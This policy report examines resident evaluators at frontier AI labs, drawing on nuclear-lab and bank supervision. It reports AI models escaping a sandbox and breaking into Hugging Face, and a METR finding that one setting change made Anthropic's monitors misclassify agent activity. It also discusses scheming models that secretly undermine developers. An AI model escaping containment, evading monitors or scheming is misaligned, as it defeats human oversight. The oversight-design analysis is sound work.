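Before 2026, AI labs had little experience of hosting resident officials or evaluators. The idea gained support after July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation company that looks for models that work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

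In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit evaluators with access like that of employees, whether or not other labs did the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls this as the first step of a plan for governments and companies to jointly control the pace of AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave more general support. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Musk also suggested that leading American and Chinese labs test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

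On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the lab, keep editorial control, and never take payment that depends on what they find.
2. Each lab admits several organisations with different expertise, and they can say publicly where they disagree.
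3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the lab's board. The lab may redact only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. The lab can't retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

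Several signatories run organisations that could get this work, so they have an interest in labs accepting the idea, but the conditions are sensible. The third condition has the largest loophole, because a lab can describe almost anything about how it trains models as intellectual property. The letter also leaves out what happens when a lab ignores a finding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves, and that someone has to require companies to fix what the testers find.

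Apollo has a narrower design. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the lab states its safety claims and the evaluators try to prove or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a lab should be able to make about models that might secretly undermine their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
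- Demanding tests found no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- Staff or monitors would notice a model reasoning about it.

Suppose Dunmore makes the third claim about a quarter in which its AI agents ran a million sessions. The evaluator finds that the monitoring software covered 90% of them. One clear attempt at sabotage in the records would disprove the claim. If there is none, the evaluator can report only that the claim is unproven, because nobody has checked the other 100,000 sessions. This is much more informative than reporting no cause for concern. But the lab may word its claims carefully, and an evaluator who spends all their time on four claims may miss a problem that none of them covers. A government customer could reduce these risks by writing the claims into the contract and leaving its residents some time to look for other problems.

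### Officials or outside experts

Leicht wants the residents to come from independent organisations. Leicht argues that the government has too few people who understand frontier AI, and that its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. A team in one department could lose its role if another department won, whereas an outside organisation could work for whichever won. Evaluators also already know the labs' staff and habits, while staff would go quiet in a Slack channel if officials from the National Security Agency joined it. Leicht also considers officials too intrusive, and compares their presence to the Chinese Communist Party's involvement in Chinese companies.

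*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, instead proposes placing a dedicated team of federal examiners in the companies that develop the most advanced AI, with full access to facilities and models during development. It cites the DCMA's staff in weapons plants and the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks as precedents. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation, which partly answers Leicht's worry about intrusion. The SAFE AI Act would also use government evaluators.

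The law gives officials some advantages. Lying to a federal official about a matter within the agency's responsibility is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, while an employee who misleads a nonprofit evaluator usually risks only their job. Federal employees who leak a company's trade secrets also commit a crime, which should reassure a lab. Officials with security clearances can also check how a model is used in classified work, which many outside experts can't access.

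Leicht's point about expertise is the most convincing, at least for now. His point about departmental rivalry matters less to an agency that already has a contract with the lab, because the agency knows who is in charge of that contract. He also accepts that the government would need some experts of its own to oversee the evaluators. The best arrangement for a government customer is probably a few officials who can demand access and report directly to the agency, with outside specialists to run the difficult tests. The NRC similarly sends specialists to support its resident inspectors.

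### What the labs have allowed so far

Outside evaluators had gained some access before the September promises. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In March, METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. It found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify the activity of its internal AI agents, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. The attack showed the value of on-site access, because METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

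After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested more complete records when the first set was inadequate. But they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

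Since the promises, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only labs that have announced embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six-person METR team had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions.

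The terms improved within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had agreed to older terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

Under the newer terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

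A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. A government customer could avoid this problem by requiring the lab, in its contract, to let cleared officials read the full version.

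OpenAI moved more cautiously. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that METR had found several new vulnerabilities during a trial exercise. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research organisation) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

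OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand that it remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes frank conversations useful mainly as hints about where to look for records.

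Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right, since an employee isn't normally limited to selected models and data for a four-month project. He also notes that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

A lab that volunteers to admit evaluators also takes a risk that labs admitting nobody avoid. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court might order evaluators to hand over what they have learned, as happened with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A contract or law that applied to every lab would remove the advantage of keeping evaluators out.

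### Weak points

The most obvious problem is that residents are outnumbered, but Dunmore's six officials don't have to talk to everyone to find something. Suppose they have access to 100,000 work messages a day and each reads 200 chosen at random, so that together they read 1.2% of the total. If ten messages a day mention a secret training run, the officials have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one on a given day, and a 97% chance over 30 days. A targeted search would do better. The calculation assumes that the officials recognise what they read, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not, and that the people involved use channels the officials can see.

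Lab staff may avoid channels that stationed officials can read. Those who want to hide something can talk in person or use private phones, and even honest staff may worry that an official will misread a joke. A large project is hard to run this way, though, because hundreds of engineers would have to coordinate without a shared written record, mistakes would take longer to fix, and every person who knew the secret could report it. The officials can also watch for a busy channel that suddenly goes quiet. A project with five people could avoid almost all of these problems.

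A lab can also stage what it shows. For example, it might give residents a tidy copy of a monitoring system while the real one has gaps. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an honest copy can be inaccurate, since labs constantly change their internal systems. Residents can guard against this by working on the live system, choosing their own samples and making unannounced checks. Maintaining a convincing fake for people who are there every day would take a lot of work, and one careless employee could expose it. A lab can more easily limit what the agreement covers. If it covers one training run, the lab can be completely open about that run without disclosing anything about the next.

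Capture is harder to detect because the residents may not notice it. They eat with the staff, come to like them, and may hope for a job at the lab. Leicht thinks the danger is greatest while labs choose their own evaluators, and expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires their presence. Money can also lead to capture. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. Limits on the length of a posting help, as in nuclear and bank supervision, and so do waiting periods before an evaluator can join a lab. But rotation wouldn't have solved the problem at Davis-Besse, because the whole agency had a good opinion of the owner and new inspectors would have shared it.

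Residents also create a security risk. Six more people with wide access give a foreign intelligence service six more targets, and their home organisation may have weaker defences than the lab. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to run up charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

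On-site work carries less risk of a leak than remote testing, because the lab doesn't have to send passwords or model data over the internet. The lab can also issue its own computers and log everything the residents open. But the lab can then see from the logs what the residents are investigating, which gives it time to prepare an explanation or hide the evidence. Residents could keep their notes on a separate government computer that holds no lab data, and open many extra files so that the lab can't tell which ones matter.

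## How the federal government oversees its national laboratories

Contractors run all but one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Some design nuclear weapons, and others do basic research or operate supercomputers. Like a frontier AI lab, a national laboratory does work that few outsiders understand well enough to judge. The main difference is that the government owns the laboratory. Even so, serious failures have surprised the government.

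### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

The federal government has used contractors to run laboratories since the Second World War, when the Army hired the University of California to run Los Alamos in New Mexico. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor manages them under a management and operating contract. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) defines such a contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled site, such as a research or testing establishment, on the government's behalf. The site must work wholly or mainly on the agency's own programmes.

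The contractor supplies the senior managers and employs the staff. Because the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, federal auditors have the wide access to cost records described earlier. The government also owns most of the records that the contractor creates. If the government replaces the contractor, nearly all the staff keep their jobs under a new employer. This has happened twice at Los Alamos, in 2006 and 2018, and both times the scientists, the plutonium and the files stayed at the lab.

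The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, is responsible for the weapons laboratories and plants. It keeps a site office, now usually called a field office, at or near each one. The office's federal employees watch operations, approve safety documents and direct the contractor's work. They resemble the six resident officials at Dunmore, the imaginary AI lab, except that they also represent the customer. The head of a site office wants the contractor to avoid accidents but also to deliver warheads on time.

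### The yearly grade and the fee

Each year the department gives the contractor a performance plan. The 2014 plan for Los Alamos, which the Department of Energy (2018) released in redacted form, sets the criteria for judging the laboratory and deciding its award fee. The contractor earns this fee only to the extent that the government rates its work highly. At the end of the year the contractor submits a self-assessment, federal offices add their own evidence, and NNSA grades each objective. A senior official then decides the fee.

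The sums for Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, show how this works. They come from the letter in which NNSA set the contractor's fee for fiscal year 2013:

| Objective | Available ($ million) | Earned ($ million) | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 11.05 | 9.17 | 83% |
| Other national security work | 2.76 | 2.43 | 88% |
| Science and engineering | 2.76 | 2.51 | 91% |
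| Operations and management | 8.29 | 6.63 | 80% |
| Leadership | 2.76 | 1.11 | 40% |

NNSA then deducted $365,000 for a single acid-splash accident, leaving the contractor with $21.5 million of a possible $27.6 million.

Because of the low grade for leadership, the contractor lost money and also missed the extra year that good grades could add to its contract. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 4* reports that NNSA had just begun requiring a laboratory to earn 80% of the fee in all five areas, instead of four of the five, to get an extension. Livermore and Los Alamos both missed an extension for the first time. They had also fallen short the year before, but NNSA had waived the requirement.

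Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, sued to obtain the evaluation behind the Los Alamos waiver. The group's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014) puts the laboratory's 2012 rating at 68%, against a required 80%. Congress later ordered NNSA to report any such waiver to its committees. The episode suggests that an agency finds it hard to punish a contractor it depends on, even after grading it below the required score, and that publishing the grades helps.

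### Checks by the contractor and by outsiders

No site office can watch thousands of people, so the department requires contractors to find and correct their own faults through a contractor assurance system. This includes internal audits, lists of broken equipment, reports of near misses and measures of how quickly managers fix problems. Federal staff are supposed to check that the system works and then rely on much of the information it produces.

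The department also has assessors who do not answer to the offices that run the laboratories. Its Office of Enterprise Assessments reviews safety and security and has an enforcement branch that can investigate contractors. In 2017, for example, it investigated how people gained unauthorised access to classified information at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE Notifies Y-12 Manager of Investigation of Classified Info Breach*. The contractor had told the department two weeks earlier that the matter was closed. The department's Inspector General can investigate the contractors and the federal officials who oversee them.

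Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as a body separate from the Energy Department, to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at the weapons sites. It now covers more than 150 facilities. The board has five seats and had about 90 staff in 2019. Ten of the staff positions were for resident inspectors, two at each of five sites, who send the board a weekly report. Two inspectors at a site with thousands of workers are spread much more thinly than Dunmore's six officials or the residents at commercial nuclear plants.

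GAO stresses that the board cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. It can require a report from the Secretary, and it can make formal recommendations, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject with reasons.

Suppose a resident inspector notices that a ventilation alarm in a plutonium building has been off for a month. The finding could reach the contractor's fee as follows:

1. The inspector tells the contractor and the site office, and describes the fault in the weekly report. Usually the contractor fixes the alarm and the matter ends there.
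2. If it doesn't, the board writes to the Secretary and demands an answer by a set date. For a larger problem, such as neglected alarms across the site, it can make a recommendation.
3. If the Secretary accepts the recommendation, the department draws up a plan and the site office directs the contractor to carry it out.
4. At the end of the year, NNSA decides whether the fault shows poor management. If so, it lowers the grade for operations, and the fee falls.
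5. A contractor with enough low grades earns no more extensions. NNSA lets the contract run out and invites other companies to bid.

NNSA has a say in the last two steps, but the board does not. If NNSA marks the contractor down, it may have to admit that its own site office overlooked the alarm.

Even the early steps can be slow. In February 2019 the board made a recommendation about hazards at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. The department wrote its plan without consulting the board's staff, who found that it did not address the board's main concern. The board repeated the recommendation and held a public meeting, and the department agreed to start again. The board declared itself satisfied with the new plan in September 2020, 19 months after the original recommendation.

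### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its wall. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The government spent about $150 million on the plant's security that year.

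The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that alarms went off but guards responded badly. A camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. Another security feature would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone, but it wasn't working either, and nobody knew for how long. Officials who tested the equipment had checked only that it sent a signal.

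Federal officials at the site office and contractor officials both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together. Federal officials told the Inspector General that under the contractor assurance system they "could no longer intervene" as long as the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a temporary substitute, such as sending a guard to look. Superiors had also told one official that the site office should evaluate only whether the contractor got the work done, not how.

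Good reports from the plant reassured officials in Washington. The site office's quarterly reports praised the plant's security, but they relied on the contractor's self-assessments. NNSA then used those reports to give the contractor high ratings. The contractor, the site office and NNSA all appeared to have judged the plant's security, when only the contractor had. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the contractor had rated its own management of security "excellent".

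In an independent assessment two months before the break-in, the department's own assessors found that the plant would very probably detect an intruder. The alarms did detect the intruders, but the assessors had examined only the alarm system and had not tested whether anyone would respond properly.

NNSA ordered the operating contractor to explain why it should keep its contract, and put it in charge of the guards, who had worked for a separate company. A new contractor took over the plant in 2014, but NNSA had started the competition for the contract before the break-in. Project On Government Oversight's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* cites a later Inspector General's report, which found that the plant had spent over $50 million on a new security system that still needed extensive re-engineering. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* also found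 that the assurance system had failed to stop a leak of guards' test material.

The Inspector General recommended that NNSA periodically conduct its own in-depth security reviews, check whether the contractor's information was accurate and complete, and make clear when its local officials could step in. The last of these would have been the easiest to do in advance, because NNSA only had to tell the officials what they were allowed to do. The Inspector General did not recommend abolishing contractor assurance.

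### The drum from Los Alamos

On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Los Alamos had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. Radioactive material reached the surface through a ventilation shaft and gave 21 workers low doses of radiation. The repository did not take in waste again until 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) estimated that the accident would cost nearly $1 billion.

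NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) records that Los Alamos completed all 127 of its main weapons milestones and rates its weapons work "Very Good". But NNSA graded operations "Unsatisfactory", and the contractor scored zero in that area, according to a memo from the laboratory's director in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Performance Takes Hit From WIPP Incident Despite Exceeding Expectations*.

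The contractor would still have earned a substantial fee under the ordinary grades. NNSA went further by declaring a "first-degree" performance failure, a category that covered accidents causing more than $2.5 million in damage or clean-up costs. It cut the fee to $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million. It also refused to extend the contract and took back an extension the contractor had already earned.

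The lost $57 million was about 6% of the estimated cost of the accident. It was still a large loss for a company set up to run one laboratory, because the government reimbursed its costs and the fee was its profit. The company also eventually lost the contract. NNSA announced in late 2015 that it would invite new bids, and a different consortium took over in November 2018, nearly five years after the drum burst. The University of California belonged to both consortia.

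A Department of Energy board that investigated the accident at the repository criticised the operator's part in it and its poor response. The department then used a clause in the contract to cut a fee that the operator had otherwise earned. The department's *FY14 NWP Fee Scorecards* describes an initial cut of 25%, up to half of which the operator could win back by completing five recovery tasks. The operator performed well on two of them. Leaving some money to win back makes sense, because a contractor that has already lost its whole fee has little financial reason to hurry.

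New Mexico's environment department fined Los Alamos $36.6 million. The Energy Department had just punished the contractor itself, but because the government owned both sites, the department joined the contractor in arguing that the state had no power to impose the fine.

### The order that narrowed the safety board's access

Contractors and officials had long complained that the safety board did too much. In April 2017 a council of the national laboratories' directors argued that the department had let the board become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including work that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The department, which was looking for rules to cut, set up a group to review its dealings with the board. That review led to Order 140.1, which the department issued on 14 May 2018, less than three weeks after the board first saw a draft.

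The order replaced a manual that told staff to cooperate fully. The law gave the board access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", but the order left out those words, so the department would decide what the board needed. GAO found several other restrictions that had no basis in the law:

- The department could withhold drafts and keep the board's staff out of meetings where officials were still making up their minds.
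- The order did not apply to facilities where an accident would endanger only people on the site.
- It defined public safety as the safety of people outside the site boundary, which put the workers beyond the board's concern.

NNSA soon barred the board's staff from deliberations at Pantex on nuclear explosive safety, which they had observed for about 25 years. Contractors' employees were no longer sure whether they could talk to an inspector without a federal official in the room. The Deputy Energy Secretary told the board in August 2018 that the order only clarified who did what. No board member agreed, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*.

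Congress sided with the board in December 2019, when it amended the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access", confirmed that this access included deliberations and facilities of every hazard level, and stated that the board's work covered employees and contractors. The department and the board must now both report to Congress twice a year on any written request for information that the Secretary has refused. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 140.1A, Interface with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2020) replaced the old order on 15 June 2020.

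Under the new wording, the Secretary can still refuse information to a person who doesn't need it for their duties, and the department and the board disagreed about how broadly that exception applied. Delay can also obstruct the board as effectively as refusal. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, NNSA required five senior managers to review each document before it went to the board's headquarters. Another part of the department at the same site let contractors reply directly, and it handled nearly seven times as many requests with much less delay. In May 2020 the board complained to the Secretary about ten overdue requests, and NNSA supplied everything shortly afterwards, so the delay was probably unnecessary.

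### Too much oversight or too little

While the Inspector General was warning about weak oversight at Y-12, other reviewers found that the government interfered too much. Congress asked a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, to examine how the government ran its nuclear weapons sites. Augustine told Congress in March 2014 that the experiment of making NNSA semi-autonomous "has failed" (American Institute of Physics, *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2014). The panel's final report in November made 19 main recommendations. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) reviewed them and listed risk avoidance, excessive control and too little attention to results among the concerns about NNSA's management.

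The panel objected to transactional oversight, in which officials approve or check individual decisions instead of judging the overall result. A separate commission on all the national laboratories reached a similar conclusion in October 2015. It wanted the department to tell laboratories what to achieve and let them decide how, in return for openness about their work. Both reviews also recommended replacing award fees with fixed ones, partly because contractors and officials put so much effort into a yearly grade, which could distract them from the work.

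The reviewers have a point about the grade, but the Y-12 site office had tried something close to letting the contractor decide how to do the work, and it failed. The two complaints can be reconciled because approving decisions and observing work are different activities. An official who must sign off on every purchase slows the laboratory down and may learn little about its safety, while walking along the fence and asking why a camera is broken takes up only a few minutes of the contractor's time. NNSA could have required fewer approvals and still done more inspections of its own. A later National Academies panel reported that NNSA had taken a number of steps to address the concerns about its management.

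### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed more than 300 NNSA employees, by most press accounts, including some who oversaw contractors at weapons sites. It reversed most of the dismissals within days.

The safety board's problem lasted longer. The board needs three members for a quorum, and a resignation in January left it with two. Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) reported that the acting chairman's term ended on 18 October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Without a quorum, the board can't make formal recommendations, its strongest way to press the department. The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access was part of the cause. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the law stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so a seat becomes empty if the President and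 Senate don't fill it in time.

The board had prepared for this. Before leaving, the acting chairman gave senior staff the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The technical staff kept working, including on a review of the plutonium building at Los Alamos. In November the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) put organisational health and resources first among the board's challenges for fiscal 2026. An administration that disliked the board's findings could weaken it by leaving its seats empty, without issuing another Order 140.1.

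### What would work at a private AI lab

Dunmore owns its chips, its model weights and its offices, and the government is only one of its customers. This makes withholding the fee a weaker penalty. Suppose Dunmore has $10 billion in yearly revenue and a government agreement worth $200 million that year, $40 million of which depends on its grade. Even if the government withheld all $40 million, Dunmore would lose 0.4% of its revenue. A yearly grade could still matter if it also decided whether Dunmore could renew the agreement or bid for other federal work.

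The government also couldn't replace Dunmore's managers and keep the lab. If it ended the agreement, the chips and most of the staff would stay with the company. It could limit the damage by negotiating a right to keep the weights and training records of any model it had paid for, and to have another company run that model. The government could then keep using the current model, but it still wouldn't have a team able to build the next one.

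The access rules are easier to copy because they don't depend on who owns the site. The agreement could state that the resident officials decide what information they need, and that their access includes drafts and meetings where managers are still deciding whether to release a model. It could also set a deadline for answering each request, which may matter as much as the right of access, given what happened at Savannah River. Finally, it could require that every refusal or late reply be reported to someone outside the office that buys the model.

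Six officials would have to rely on Dunmore's own monitoring for much of their information, as site offices rely on their contractors'. They could avoid the mistake at Y-12 by testing a sample of the monitors themselves and by reviewing faults as a group rather than one at a time. If Dunmore reports that 2% of its monitors are down each day, the officials should check whether the same monitors fail every day and whether they all cover one group of AI agents. The agreement should also let the officials demand a repair even when Dunmore has a temporary fix in place.

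The national laboratory model would fit a future national AI project much better. If the government built a computing cluster and hired a lab to run it, the government would own the chips, weights and logs, and could replace the operator without moving them. The government would also share the blame for an accident, as it did in New Mexico, so the project would need an overseer outside the agency in charge. The operator would probably still develop commercial models on its own chips. Since staff, code and training data could move between the two sites, the contract would have to let officials follow them onto the company's premises.

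## How bank examiners supervise large banks

Federal officials called examiners continuously review a large bank's books, controls and management. They see more of its internal business than officials see at almost any other private company, even though the bank, like an AI lab, owns its offices, computers and records. Congress gives examiners this wide access because the government insures deposits and because the failure of one big bank can bring down others.

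### Who examines a large bank

Two agencies do most of this work at the biggest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own these banks and other businesses. It delegates the daily work to twelve regional Reserve Banks, and the one in New York oversees most of the largest holding companies.

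Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe how the New York Fed organised its supervision of large financial firms in 2014. They worked there, and they set out to explain the job without judging how well it was done. Each of the largest firms had its own team of 9 to 21 people, averaging 13. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or computer failures, added about nine more per firm. A senior officer led each team and dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. The other members each followed one part of the firm, such as its finances, a major line of business or its progress in correcting faults, and met the managers in charge of it.

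These teams are small compared with the banks. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank had about 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 4,000 employees. Dunmore, the imaginary lab, has one resident official for every 500. Bank examiners therefore depend much more than Dunmore's officials do on reports the institution produces about itself.

### From a daily report to a formal demand

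Most of the routine work is what the New York Fed calls continuous monitoring. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the bank's businesses, risks and internal controls, and it can ask for any other report or data the bank produces. The reports are too long for anyone to study in full, so the team mostly looks for changes. Examiners pay particular attention to the papers that go to senior managers and the board, because these show what the decision-makers knew. They also ask several people the same question, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. Eisenbach and colleagues give "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as an example of a question examiners ask.

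If a change looks worrying, the team can investigate informally or open a targeted examination. In a targeted examination, the examiners write to the bank for information, set out the questions they want to answer, and test the bank's practices against its own rules or those of its competitors. They may check individual transactions. Their superiors review the findings before the bank receives them. A targeted examination takes longer than an informal inquiry, but it reserves staff time for the work.

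At Dunmore, the daily report might list how many chips each project used and how many AI agents ran without monitoring. If the number of unmonitored agents doubled in a week, the officials could open a targeted examination and pull the records of 200 agent sessions themselves.

When examiners find a fault, they can choose among several kinds of demand. The table shows how many of each kind the twelve largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received between January 2011 and November 2014. The counts come from Eisenbach and colleagues, who rounded them to the nearest ten.

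| Action | What it requires | Public? | Issued | Still open in November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | A fix within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 | 660 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | An urgent fix | No | 160 | 50 |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | An agreed plan covering several faults, often with limits on the firm | No | 20 | 20 |
| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order | A fix with legal force, backed by fines | Usually | 20 | 10 |

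The two mildest actions made up about 97% of the total. About half of the ordinary matters requiring attention were still open at the end of the period, and banks took 1.4 years on average to resolve the rest. An AI lab could train, release and replace a model in that time.

Examiners also give each large firm a confidential rating, usually once a year. In 2014 the scale ran from 1 (best) to 5. Since 2019 the Fed has instead graded the largest holding companies separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bank that ignores even a mild demand risks a worse rating, and a poor rating can stop it from merging with another bank or opening branches. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank with examiners, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether examiners follow up.

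### What happened when the examiners left

It is hard to measure whether examination makes banks safer. Examiners spend the most time at the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison would make their visits look harmful.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* by studying an office move. Savings and loan associations took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the government moved the office that supervised them in five southern and south-western states from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned. Two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 associations spread over 550,000 square miles, and supervision did not return to normal for about two years. The rules stayed the same, and the move had nothing to do with the condition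 of the associations.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the federally chartered associations in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Risky property investments, as a share of assets, rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district on average, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The associations there also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, improved slightly, which made them look safer. But they had padded it with doubtful items, and without those items their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other associations.

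The extra risk raised the odds of failure by about 30%. By a rough calculation, it led to 24 more failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. The fall in oil prices that also hurt the region is unlikely to explain the result, because similar commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors, did not take the same risks.

In early 1986 the government sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. They knew nothing about the associations beforehand, but the build-up of risky investments stopped.

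Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied the effect of extra supervision on banks that were already supervised. A bank of a given size may be among the five largest in one Federal Reserve district but rank far lower in another. Using supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014, they found that top-ranked banks in a district got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, the top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower shares of non-performing loans and steadier earnings, with about the same growth and profits. By their estimate, 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9% to 10% lower volatility of earnings.

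This comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked bank was similar enough, so it cannot show how well supervision works at a firm like JPMorgan. All five researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in the answer. The Dallas evidence is more convincing because of the way supervision disappeared, although it comes from small lenders in the 1980s. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a bank research conference, reports that earlier intervention at failing banks saves the insurance fund money but reduces lending, a drawback that Hirtle and colleagues did not find.

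### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, it tripled the face value of these contracts, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Some trades made from London were so large that other traders nicknamed the unknown buyer the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

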